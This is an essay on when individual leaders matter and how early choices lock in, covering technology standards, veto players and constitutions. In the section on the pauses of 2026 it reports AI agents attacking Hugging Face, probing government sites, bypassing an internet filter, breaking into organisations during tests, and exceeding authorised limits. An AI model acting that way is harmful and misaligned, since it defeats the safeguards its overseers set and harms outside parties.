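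The 24% comes from simulations that compare standard deviations. Statisticians usually measure variation by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Growth within countries has a standard deviation of 6 points, so a 1.5-point spread among leaders accounts for only (1.5/6)², or about 6%, of the variance. Leaders matter on either measure, but most of the variation in annual growth within countries has other causes.

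Berry and Fowler found a leader effect in countries that had switched between democracy and autocracy, weaker evidence of one in permanent autocracies, and no sign of one in countries that had always been democracies. American governors affected state revenue and property crime but not employment or income. That seems plausible, since governors control budgets much more directly than economies.

It also takes a long time to recognise an exceptional individual. Sports coaches showed some of the clearest effects in the study, yet luck could explain every National Football League coach's record over the first four seasons. People who judge the head of an AI company by a few years of success have much less evidence than football fans have when they judge a coach.

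### Company executives

*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed top managers as they moved from one company to another. If companies borrow less whenever a particular manager arrives, the manager is probably part of the reason. The paper found that differences between managers accounted for a significant part of the differences between companies in investment, finance and organisation. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) used the same approach and found that managers also affect a company's exposure to market-wide risk.

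A manager's effect is hard to isolate because boards choose managers. A board that wants to borrow less may hire someone known for caution, and the company might then have cut its debts under any of the candidates. Trends can also be mistaken for a manager's effect. When Berry and Fowler applied their shuffling test to nearly 600 large American companies, they found no significant effect of the chief executive on eight of the nine outcomes. The exception was how much cash the company held, and even that is weak evidence, because if the nine tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one false positive.

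Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, studied chief executives' departures that the board hadn't brought about, including deaths, and found that company policies changed no more than usual afterwards. Policies changed more after departures that the board had chosen, which suggests that boards often decide on a new direction and then find a person to match. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017) studied 240 sudden deaths of chief executives and found that share prices reacted more strongly in recent decades than in the 1950s. This shows that investors have come to think chief executives matter more, but not whether that belief is correct.

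Chief executives may all perform about equally well because companies hire them carefully, as Berry and Fowler note. Replacing one with another would then change little, but replacing one with a random person could be a disaster. The results apply less to founders who control their own boards, such as Musk and Zuckerberg, who are closer to autocrats without a legislature than to hired chief executives.

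All these studies measure growth, war, democracy or profit over two decades at most, not over centuries. The shuffling test, as Berry and Fowler use it, assumes that leaders affect outcomes only while they are in office, so a founder whose institution benefited every successor would get little credit for it. *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context* (Smith and Gray, 2021) adapts the test to long pre-modern records, but a longer record doesn't by itself reveal longer-lasting effects. The studies can still help identify the situations in which a person makes a difference at all.

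### The conditions for personal influence

In *Personality and Politics* (1969), the political scientist Fred Greenstein distinguished two ideas that people often confuse. An act is dispensable if the outcome would have been the same without it. An actor is dispensable if anyone else in that position would have done the same thing. When a president orders a counter-attack after an invasion, the order may change the course of the war and so be indispensable, but the president is dispensable because almost any other president would have given it.

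Greenstein thought an individual's acts were more likely to matter when the situation was unstable enough for a small push to change it, when the person was close to the point of decision, and when the person had unusual skill. Evidence from autocracies suggests that acts are also more likely to matter when few others can block them. Even when an act matters, it matters who holds the office only if the people who might have held it differ from one another.

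Gautam Mukunda's *Indispensable* (2012) examines when it matters which person leads an organisation. Organisations filter their leaders. Many people judge a candidate who spends decades rising through a party or a company, and they tend to reject anyone too unusual. The remaining candidates are much alike, so it matters little which of them gets the job. A leader who reaches the top quickly, or by an unusual route, has escaped most of this filtering and may be far better or far worse than the usual candidate. Mukunda sorted American presidents by how much filtering they had gone through and found the unfiltered ones over-represented at both the top and bottom of historians' rankings. His best-known example is Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single term in Congress.

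The rankings are a weak point in this evidence because historians rate presidents partly by the crises they faced, and a country in crisis may be more willing to elect an outsider. The crisis would then explain both the unusual president and the extreme rating. The theory does fit the business results well, though, since big companies filter their executives heavily and those executives are hard to tell apart.

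Filtering matters for military decisions too. An officer normally needs decades of promotions to become a general, so Mukunda's theory would predict that replacing one general with another usually makes little difference. Politicians who command armies come from more varied backgrounds. For *Why Leaders Fight*, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015) collected the life histories of more than 2,400 heads of state and government from 1875 to 2004. Leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were especially likely to start armed disputes, and former rebels were also more aggressive than average. These are correlations, and a country that expects a fight may pick a leader with a military past. The assassination study, which is better evidence of causation, found no effect on the start of new wars. It seems safer to conclude that a leader's background affects his inclination to use force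 than that it often decides whether there is a war.

On these criteria, the heads of AI companies have a good chance of mattering as individuals. The rules for advanced AI are unsettled, and the heads are directly involved in the decisions. Several also went through little filtering. Zuckerberg has run his company since he founded it as a student, and Musk, Altman and Amodei lead companies they helped to found. Pichai, who rose through Google for more than a decade before taking charge, is the most filtered of the five. In government, Hegseth was a television presenter before he became defence secretary, an unusual route to that office.

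Investors and customers filter founders, since a founder who can't raise billions of dollars doesn't end up with an advanced AI company. This probably selects for people who are confident and willing to take risks, so the five may resemble each other in the traits that affect whether they would slow down.

### What speed does to a decision

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. To show how this would affect decision-making, they imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

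If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But people can't think or talk ten times faster, and many institutions work to fixed schedules. The American drug regulator, for example, must give 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, which may be one reason a key meeting on a Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

Having more time to deliberate may have changed the US decision in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the discussions and later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. He was judging with hindsight, and this is only one case.

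When there is less time to decide, fewer people will probably also take part in the decision. Someone with 20 minutes can consult whoever is nearby, but a court, a legislature or a part-time board can't meet that quickly. Their constraints would then stop working in practice even if no one had repealed them, and whoever is present would have more discretion.

It's less clear that speed makes the *person* matter more. People under pressure often fall back on an existing plan. A chief executive who has an hour to respond to a dangerous result may simply follow the company's safety policy, as might any other chief executive. The people who wrote the policy months earlier, when they had time to argue about it, would then have the influence.

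In the same way, legislators can unintentionally settle a question years before it arises. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites a study of how American social media platforms first handled deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people. The platforms removed deepfakes reported for breaching copyright but left up those reported for breaching privacy, because existing laws specifically covered only the copyright complaints.

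### What competitors do to a decision

A company head can be hard to remove and still make little difference to the outcome. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to reinstate him within days. But his refusal to release a model would change little if a rival soon offered an equally capable one, just as refusing a military contract would change little if a rival accepted it.

As a rough rule, withholding a model delays the technology by the length of the pause or by the company's lead over the next developer willing to release, whichever is shorter. A company with a four-month lead that pauses for a year delays the technology by four months. If its lead is two weeks, the same pause delays the technology by two weeks, and the company loses its lead.

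The leading AI companies were close together in 2026. In early September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. But a company can have a big lead in one field, such as cybersecurity, that doesn't show in an overall score, and its restraint there could still matter a great deal.

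Competition also does less to make executives replaceable when the choice isn't about capability. A rival can supply an equally strong model, but it may not train that model to have the same values or offer it to the same customers. Who the executive is therefore probably matters more for these choices than for the pace of progress.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies slowed down in the second half of 2026. In July OpenAI found that a swarm of its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

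A second pause came in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that an agent in training had bypassed an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. At the end of the month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

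These decisions are good evidence that competition still leaves the companies some choice. OpenAI stopped even though it was in a close race and had a strong commercial reason to continue.

They are much weaker evidence that Altman made the difference. It is unclear whether he, the board or the safety staff made the final decision. Companies with other leaders also acted similarly. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though he suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). When leaders with such different opinions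 react to trouble in much the same way, the trouble probably explains their reactions more than their personalities do.

Competitors kept releasing models throughout. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it led Artificial Analysis's table. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, though it restricted access at first. Neither company could have built its model in response to OpenAI's pause, since development takes months. Both were already close enough to OpenAI, whether behind or ahead, that customers had alternatives. It is hard to know whether either model could match GPT-6.1 Astra's capabilities, because OpenAI never released it.

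Rivals can also copy restraint. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). If promises like this hold, an executive's main influence may be on what competitors feel obliged to match. But admitting evaluators demands less of a company than a pause, and after the events of July OpenAI had other reasons to make that promise. Convincing evidence of personal influence would require two companies with similar models and similar incidents, one of which paused while the other continued.

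## How adoption and investment make a choice costly to reverse

A decision can outlast the person who made it because other people build on it. They buy equipment that fits it, train staff to use it and expect everyone else to keep following it. An option also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. The original choice can last without anyone defending it, because undoing it gets more expensive as more people rely on it.

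### The urn

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates this with an urn, following W. Brian Arthur. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

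At the start, every long-run share of red between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The share settles down as the urn fills, because each new ball makes up less of the total. With r red and b blue balls in the urn, the expected long-run share of red is

m = r / (r + b), with a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m) / (r + b + 1)).

Suppose the first 10 draws include 8 reds. The urn now holds 9 red balls and 3 blue, so the expected long-run share of red is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Red could still easily end up at 0.6 or 0.9. If 100 draws include 80 reds, the urn holds 81 red balls and 21 blue. The expected share is then 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the final share is unlikely to be far from 0.79.

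The formula also shows how much more an early intervention achieves than a late one. Adding one red ball before the first draw raises the expected share of red from 0.50 to 0.67. Adding one to an urn that already holds 51 of each colour raises it from 0.500 to 0.505, about a thirty-fourth as much. But an early intervention doesn't guarantee the result, since red still ends up in the minority a quarter of the time even with the extra ball at the start.

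Neither colour takes over completely in this urn because the feedback is too weak. Suppose instead that the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the number of its balls raised to the power p, so that p = 1 gives the original urn. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* explains that the shares even out over time if p is below 1, and that one colour gets all but a negligible fraction of the balls if p is above 1.

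With p = 2 and the same 9 red balls and 3 blue, the chance that the next ball is red is 81/90, or 0.90 instead of 0.75. Starting from one ball of each colour, the chance that whichever colour comes out first also takes every later draw is

4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × … ≈ 0.54.

In the original urn that chance is zero.

Oliveira, in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, shows that if p is above 1, one colour receives every new ball from some point on. Once the urn holds many balls, a colour with more than half of them will most likely keep its lead. But the number of balls the losing colour collects has a "power-law tail", so very long contests are rare but not negligibly so. Two competitors can therefore stay close for a long time in a market that one of them will eventually dominate.

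### What it costs to go back

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes a model in which the cost of reversal is easy to calculate. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

In an invented example, everyone values their favourite of two technologies, A and B, at 10 units more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds 1 unit to a technology's value. While neither technology leads by more than 10 adopters, everyone picks their favourite, and the lead drifts up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. Once A is 11 ahead, even the people who prefer B choose A, so B never gets another adopter. On average, one of the technologies reaches a lead of 11 after 121 adopters. If each earlier adopter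 adds 2 units instead, a lead of 6 is enough, and reaching it takes 36 adopters on average.

When A leads by 11, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 unit would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it. If the lead grows to 1,000, the subsidy would have to exceed 990 units, and the government would have to keep paying it to each new adopter until the lead had shrunk. A mistake that would have been cheap to correct soon after lock-in can therefore become unaffordable even if nobody makes a further decision.

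The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989), adds that people's expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse. But the 1983 model leaves out two things that matter for AI. Nobody owns the technologies in the model, so nobody can sell one at a loss to win an early lead. Adopters also choose only once, whereas a company that pays for an AI model by the month can choose again next month.

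### Where the feedback comes from

Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur's later work. A project with large fixed costs gets cheaper per unit as it grows. People learn by using a technology, and their experience leads to improvements. Many things, such as telephones, are more useful when others have the same one. And people try to pick the option they expect to win, which helps it win.

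He argues that these forces are at least as strong in politics. Someone who dislikes a law can't opt out of it as easily as an employee with an annoying boss can look for another job. Few people want to put effort into a new party unless they expect many others to join. A group that holds authority can use it to change the rules in its own favour. Mistakes are also harder to see, because politics has no equivalent of prices or profits, and a government department rarely has a competitor that could take its customers. Politicians also tend to focus on the next election, so they have little reason to make sacrifices now for a benefit that arrives much later.

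As evidence, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades, and 10 were still above it a century or more after their founding. That is impressive, but three-quarters had fallen below it. The sample also leaves out associations that never grew that large, so it overstates how durable an early start typically is.

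### Rickover and the light-water reactor

In the late 1940s Hyman Rickover, a US Navy captain, took charge of the effort to build a nuclear submarine. Engineers could cool a reactor with water, gas or liquid metal, but had little experience with any of them. For the first submarine, the *Nautilus*, Rickover chose a reactor that used ordinary water under pressure, called light water to distinguish it from heavy water. He hedged by putting a reactor cooled with liquid sodium in the second, the *Seawolf*. The sodium system leaked, and the navy replaced it with a water-cooled one.

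The design moved into civil power because it was ready. President Eisenhower wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses, and having Rickover's team adapt a navy reactor was the quickest way to do so, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*. The resulting plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up less than four years after construction began. Milton Shaw, who led the team there, became head of the government's reactor development division in 1964 and brought the navy's experience directly into civil policy.

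Westinghouse had built the reactor for the *Nautilus*, and General Electric had its own version of the light-water design. Both companies then sold plants to electricity companies at fixed prices and lost a lot of money on them. The sales gave both companies more experience and customers a reason to expect that light water would become the standard. The American government also helped European buyers with loans and fuel.

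Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make gas-cooled graphite reactors the basis of nuclear power worldwide. They sold their last such plant in 1967, to Spain. By the end of 1975, light-water reactors dominated the world market and Canada's heavy-water reactor was the only potential competitor left, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*.

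In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Cowan argues that light water reactors became dominant largely because the navy adopted them early and developed them heavily. He treats this as a case of lock-in to a technology that many considered inferior.

It is doubtful that the alternatives to light water were better. British engineers began building an advanced gas-cooled reactor at Dungeness in 1965, and it produced no electricity until 1983. A gas-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado broke down so often that its owner closed it after ten years. Cowan's supporters can answer that these designs never had the navy's money or the practice that comes from building dozens of plants. But this reply makes it very hard to test whether light water was inferior, because the test would require a mature version of a rival technology, which nobody developed.

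The Soviet navy also settled on pressurised water for most of its submarines, which suggests that another American officer would probably have chosen the same reactor as Rickover. It is less clear whether civil power stations would have used the same design without him, since the Soviet Union built large numbers of graphite power reactors as well as light-water ones. Rickover's influence may therefore have come mainly from speed. He had a working reactor to offer when a president wanted a power station quickly, and if he had been slower, another design might have been chosen.

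### The keyboard dispute

The typewriter keyboard is the example of lock-in that economists have debated longest. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that QWERTY won because typists learned it and offices bought the machines that typists knew. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but it never caught on, although US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

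In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in them. A government test in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. The dispute is about whether QWERTY's survival has done much harm.

In a later paper, as Pierson sets out, the two objected more generally that a lasting mistake is inefficient only if someone could have known better at the time. They argued that such mistakes are rare in markets, because the owner of a better technology can profit by supporting it through its early losses. Pierson replies that this doesn't apply to institutions, since nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital for one. Even a mistake that nobody could have foreseen can explain why a society went one way and not another.

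Each argument applies to a different part of AI. The companies that own AI models and chips can afford years of losses, so a much better product has a good chance of displacing an established one. But nobody would make a comparable profit by introducing better rules about who controls the technology.

### Towns that stayed and cities that came back

In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin studied places in the eastern United States where falls or rapids forced boatmen to unload their goods and carry them overland. Towns grew up there to serve the trade. Canals and railways made the carrying unnecessary in the nineteenth century, yet these places are still unusually densely populated, probably because people and businesses keep choosing to be where others already are.

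*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), by Donald Davis and David Weinstein, seems to be evidence against lock-in. Allied bombing in the Second World War destroyed about half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, yet the typical city recovered its former relative size within about 15 years. If a city owed its size to a historical accident that increasing returns had preserved, destruction on that scale should have sent many people elsewhere permanently.

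The two findings are compatible. The bombs left harbours, roads, land titles and family ties in place, and people who expected others to return had a reason to return themselves. Japan is good evidence that geography matters to where cities grow, and so that accident matters less. It also shows that destroying physical capital may not undo an established pattern. Similarly, a fire at a data centre or the bankruptcy of an AI company might change little if the engineers, contracts and expectations survived it.

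### When conventions tip

Unlike the urn model, in which no ball is ever removed, H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) lets people change their choices. Each person looks at a sample of what others did recently and chooses the best response, except that now and then someone does something else by mistake or as an experiment. The convention usually survives these deviations, but occasionally enough people deviate at once that the other option becomes the better choice and everyone switches. If deviations are rare, then over the very long run the population spends nearly all its time under whichever convention takes more deviations to overturn.

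Suppose ten people choose between two standards in every round. Two people who both use A get 2 units each, two who both use B get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. If everyone is using B, A becomes the better choice once more than a third of the group uses it, so the group moves to A if four people deviate in the same round. Moving the group from A to B takes seven people. If each person deviates 5% of the time, the group leaves B about once in 1,000 rounds and leaves A about once in 12 million.

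In this example the worse choice is far easier to overturn, but a safe option can outlast a better one that pays off only when nearly everyone joins in. Large groups also change far too slowly if they rely on chance. With 100 people, at least 34 would have to deviate at once to overturn even the worse standard, and at one round per second, waiting for that to happen by chance would take longer than the age of the universe. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that change comes much faster when people deal mostly with a few neighbours, because a small cluster can switch first and the change can then spread.

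A government can reverse an established choice deliberately instead of waiting for chance to undo it. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in 1967, although voters had overwhelmingly rejected the change twelve years earlier. A driver who switched alone would have been in serious danger, but the country could manage a switch by everyone at once. Where coordination is the main source of increasing returns, a choice may be very hard for individuals to reverse but fairly easy for an authority that can move them all together.

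### How hard each layer of AI is to change

A data centre's land, grid connection and buildings are expensive to set up and impossible to move. The chips inside age quickly, and large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years. A site will therefore probably stay in use while its equipment is replaced many times. Its location also determines which government can inspect, tax or seize the machines. An official who approves a large data centre abroad may be deciding which government will hold those powers for several generations of AI.

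Nvidia released CUDA, the software for programming its chips, in 2007, and researchers have written code for it ever since. A rival chipmaker's hardware has to run that code, or the company has to persuade people to rewrite it. The biggest developers can afford to rewrite theirs. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. University laboratories usually can't, so Nvidia's position is more secure with small customers than with the few large ones that matter most for advanced AI.

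Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year. It blamed technical obstacles and the fees that providers charge for moving data out. The figure covers all cloud computing, not only AI, and some customers stay because they are satisfied rather than stuck. The European Union's Data Act bans switching charges from January 2027, but customers who switch will still face the work of rebuilding software for another provider.

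As with the light-water reactor, a military buyer can pay a technology's early costs, tolerate high prices and train the people who later run the civil industry. A supplier of AI models also has to get its system approved for secret networks, and other contractors then build on it. But the defence department was willing to sanction Anthropic in 2026 and turn to other suppliers, which suggests that it didn't consider the cost of changing models prohibitive. The terms of use may last longer than the choice of supplier if officials copy them from one contract into the next.

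**Technical standards.** *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, points out that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting railways use it. Jedlička notes that an Act of Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" in 1846, and that the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty in the United States. Railways in the American South kept a different gauge until 1886, when they converted thousands of miles of track in two days. No single company could afford to make the change alone, but it became practical once they all agreed on a date, as in Sweden.

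A recent example in AI is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. It will be hard to displace now that so much software relies on it. But this shared standard also makes models easier to replace, which can protect customers from being locked in to one supplier, because they can connect a different model to the same tools.

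The evidence against lock-in is strongest for AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, finds that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. No company's advantage reinforced itself strongly enough to shut the others out.

Customers switched suppliers more slowly than the rankings changed. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, only 11% of teams building on AI models had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same one. Yet Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% to 25% in about a year and a half, while Anthropic's rose to 32%. In a fast-growing market, a newcomer can gain share this quickly by winning most of the new business, even if few existing customers leave their suppliers. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so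 its market share estimates deserve some caution.

Early leads have failed to last in other software markets too. *W. Brian Arthur*, the Santa Fe Institute's profile of the economist, cites Facebook versus Myspace, and Google versus Yahoo and AltaVista, as markets where a company that gets ahead can lock in its position. In both, the eventual winner started later than its rivals.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is one of the few decisions about a model that become irreversible within hours, whatever happens to the company's market share. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

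An industry can also change leaders often and still be locked in to something the leaders share. Westinghouse and General Electric competed hard for reactor orders, but both sold light-water reactors. The leading AI companies likewise all build on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Jedlička suggests that early decisions about training data and about which instructions a model should obey can leave "foundational imprints" on its successors. He gives examples but does not measure how long these imprints last. If developers copy one another's methods or train new models on the output of old ones, one company's early choice could spread to competitors and remain in use long after that company loses its lead.

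## How rules are made hard or easy to change

Sweden could move all its traffic to the other side of the road because its government had the authority to order the change. Formal rules determine who has such authority and how many others must agree before it can be used. Whoever writes these rules can make a choice hard to reverse by requiring that any change have the consent of people who are unlikely to give it.

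### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body that can block a change to a rule by refusing to agree. Suppose five bodies must all agree to a change, and each does so independently with probability 0.7. The chance that the change passes is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

Every body in this example favours most changes, yet 83% of proposals fail. With ten such bodies, 97% would fail.

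Persistence makes up for some of this. If reformers try ten times and the attempts are independent, they have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. But the same people often hold the same seats from one attempt to the next, so reformers may learn little more from ten failures in a decade than from one.

When several bodies must all approve a rule change, their decisions are rarely independent. Suppose there are five bodies, and that half the time there is a crisis, in which each independently agrees with probability 0.9. Otherwise, each independently agrees with probability 0.5. Each body's overall probability of agreeing is 0.7, but the chance that all five agree is (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.31, compared with 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17 if their decisions were fully independent. If one party controls all five and they always vote alike, the chance is 0.7, the same as with a single body.

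Opposed interests make rules harder to change. If five bodies each reject 30% of proposals but object to different ones, together they can block every proposal. The political scientist George Tsebelis, who developed the theory of veto players, therefore considered what each body wants as well as how many bodies there are. A body whose preferences lie between those of the others doesn't make change any harder, because it will accept any change that they all accept.

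A voting threshold creates veto players inside a single body. Japan's upper house has 248 members, so a two-thirds rule there gives a veto to any 83 who vote together.

The same vetoes that make a rule hard to pass make it hard to repeal. Passing or repealing a federal law on AI would require the consent of about 280 people in Washington. The first Congress to pass such a law may therefore have more influence than later ones, which would need 60 senators to change it.

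### How long constitutions last

If vetoes were enough to make a choice last, the constitutions that are hardest to amend should last longest. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tested what makes constitutions last with data on every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. They identified 792 constitutional systems, of which governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. They counted a change as an amendment if it followed the constitution's own procedure and as a replacement if it bypassed that procedure.

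The average constitution lasted 17 years. The average was 32 years in Western Europe and about ten in Africa. About 7% of constitutions lasted less than two years, half had ended by 18 years, and 19% reached 50. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, gives 19 years as the point by which half had ended.

If constitutions faced a constant risk of ending and half ended within 18 years, the risk would be about 3.8% a year, and 15% would survive to age 50. The actual share is slightly higher, which fits the study's finding that the risk tends to fall with age. But the risk peaks at around age 10 and again at around 35, and constitutions only begin to look secure at nearly 50.

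In the study's explanation, a president who runs into a constitutional limit can obey it, change it legally, or throw out the constitution. Wars and other crises give the president stronger reasons not to obey. Whether the president then changes or discards the constitution depends on how easy it is to amend and whether other people would resist. Most people will confront a ruler only if they expect others to join them, so a widely respected constitution helps them act together by giving everyone the same definition of a violation.

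Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia also wanted to run again, but they were able to have their constitutions amended, and those constitutions survived.

The statistics also show that constitutions lasted longer when they were easier to amend. A constitution that was one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was a standard deviation harder. Constitutions lasted longer, too, if a court could review laws, since judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it. Approval by a referendum or an elected convention helped them last in democracies but not in autocracies.

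Longer constitutions were slightly more durable, which the researchers had not expected. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, suggest that groups able to agree on details already trust each other, and that specific promises give powerful interests a reason to defend the text. They list inclusion, flexibility and specificity as the three features that help a constitution last.

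The gap between 70% and 13% is a prediction from a statistical model, and trust between factions may explain part of it. Countries whose factions trust each other may be more willing to adopt easy amendment rules, and their constitutions might have lasted anyway. Even so, the result is strong evidence that rigidity alone doesn't make a constitution last. Bolivia's 1828 constitution prohibited amendments for ten years, but the country replaced it after three.

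The United States Constitution is a famous exception, because it has lasted despite being short, hard to amend and the work of a narrow group. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who was still smoking at 118 and lived to 122. Copying the American design because it has lasted is the same mistake as taking up smoking because Calment lived so long.

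A constitution can also survive without preserving what its authors chose. Norway's constitution, which dates from 1814 and is the second oldest still in force, has lasted partly because later generations could discard so much of it. Norwegians have amended it 316 times. In 1851 they repealed a clause that barred Jews from the kingdom, and in 1913 they gave women the vote. They also turned a monarchy with a constitution into a parliamentary democracy.

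Political arrangements can also persist when the constitution is replaced. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards, more than any other country, and remained authoritarian through most of them. Across 92 features of the texts, the correlation between a new constitution and the one it replaced was 0.53, compared with 0.98 between the versions of a constitution before and after a year in which it was amended. A good deal therefore carries over even when a constitution is replaced. To judge whether an early choice endured, it is better to track the particular provision than the whole document.

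### Japan's constitution

By these standards, Japan's constitution should have died young. Foreign soldiers drafted it, and an occupying power can't enforce a text after it leaves.

On 1 February 1946 a newspaper published a draft constitution from the Japanese cabinet's committee. According to the National Diet Library, other papers and General MacArthur's headquarters criticised it, and the headquarters decided to take over the drafting. On 3 February MacArthur set out three principles: Japan would keep its emperor, renounce war and abolish its feudal system. His Government Section met the next day and divided the work among committees, which finished on 12 February. The Japanese government received the new draft on the 13th and in effect accepted it on the 22nd, according to the library.

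MacArthur chose the principles, but his staff had some discretion. His note would have made Japan renounce war even in self-defence. Charles Kades, the colonel who directed the drafting, left this out because he thought it unrealistic. The National Diet Library's *Original drafts of committee reports* shows that the article still banned any "Army, Navy, Air Force, or other war potential". But the omission later helped Japanese governments argue that the article allowed self-defence.

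Two junior officers wanted to prohibit amendments until 1955 and then have parliament review the constitution every ten years. Kades objected that one generation had no right to bind the next, and the section dropped the idea.

Speed helped MacArthur avoid a veto player. The Allies had given the Far Eastern Commission, an eleven-country body, authority over constitutional reform in Japan, but it didn't begin work in Washington until the end of February. By then the Japanese cabinet had accepted his draft. The commission asked him to postpone the April election so that the public could consider the text, and to send an officer to discuss it. He refused both, according to the National Diet Library.

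Explanations differ on why nobody has amended the constitution since. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of parliament and then a majority in a referendum. Country Studies emphasises that opposition parties held more than a third of the seats, and that the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed for most of the period, was comfortable under the existing text. Even Nakasone Yasuhiro, who had long campaigned for revision, played the issue down as prime minister in the 1980s. Law, in *Three Popular Misconceptions About Japanese Constitution*, puts more weight on the voters, because polls suggested that only a quarter to a third wanted to revise Article 9, which bans armed forces.

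*Amending the Constitution*, which draws on a 2015 study by McElwain and Winkler, argues that the amendment procedure is probably not the main reason a constitution goes unamended for decades. Of the constitutions now in force, 76% require a two-thirds vote of the legislature, and countries with that requirement amend their constitutions about once every nine years. At that rate, the chance of going 80 years without an amendment would be about 1 in 12,000.

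The article instead points to the constitution's unusual combination of specific rights and vague provisions on institutions. Japan's constitution leaves much of the electoral system to ordinary law, for example, so parliament can make changes that would require an amendment elsewhere. This doesn't rule out Law's explanation, because there is no consistent international data on referendums. Both explanations are probably right. The vague provisions removed most of the reasons to amend the constitution, and the prospect of a referendum discouraged the one change the LDP really wanted.

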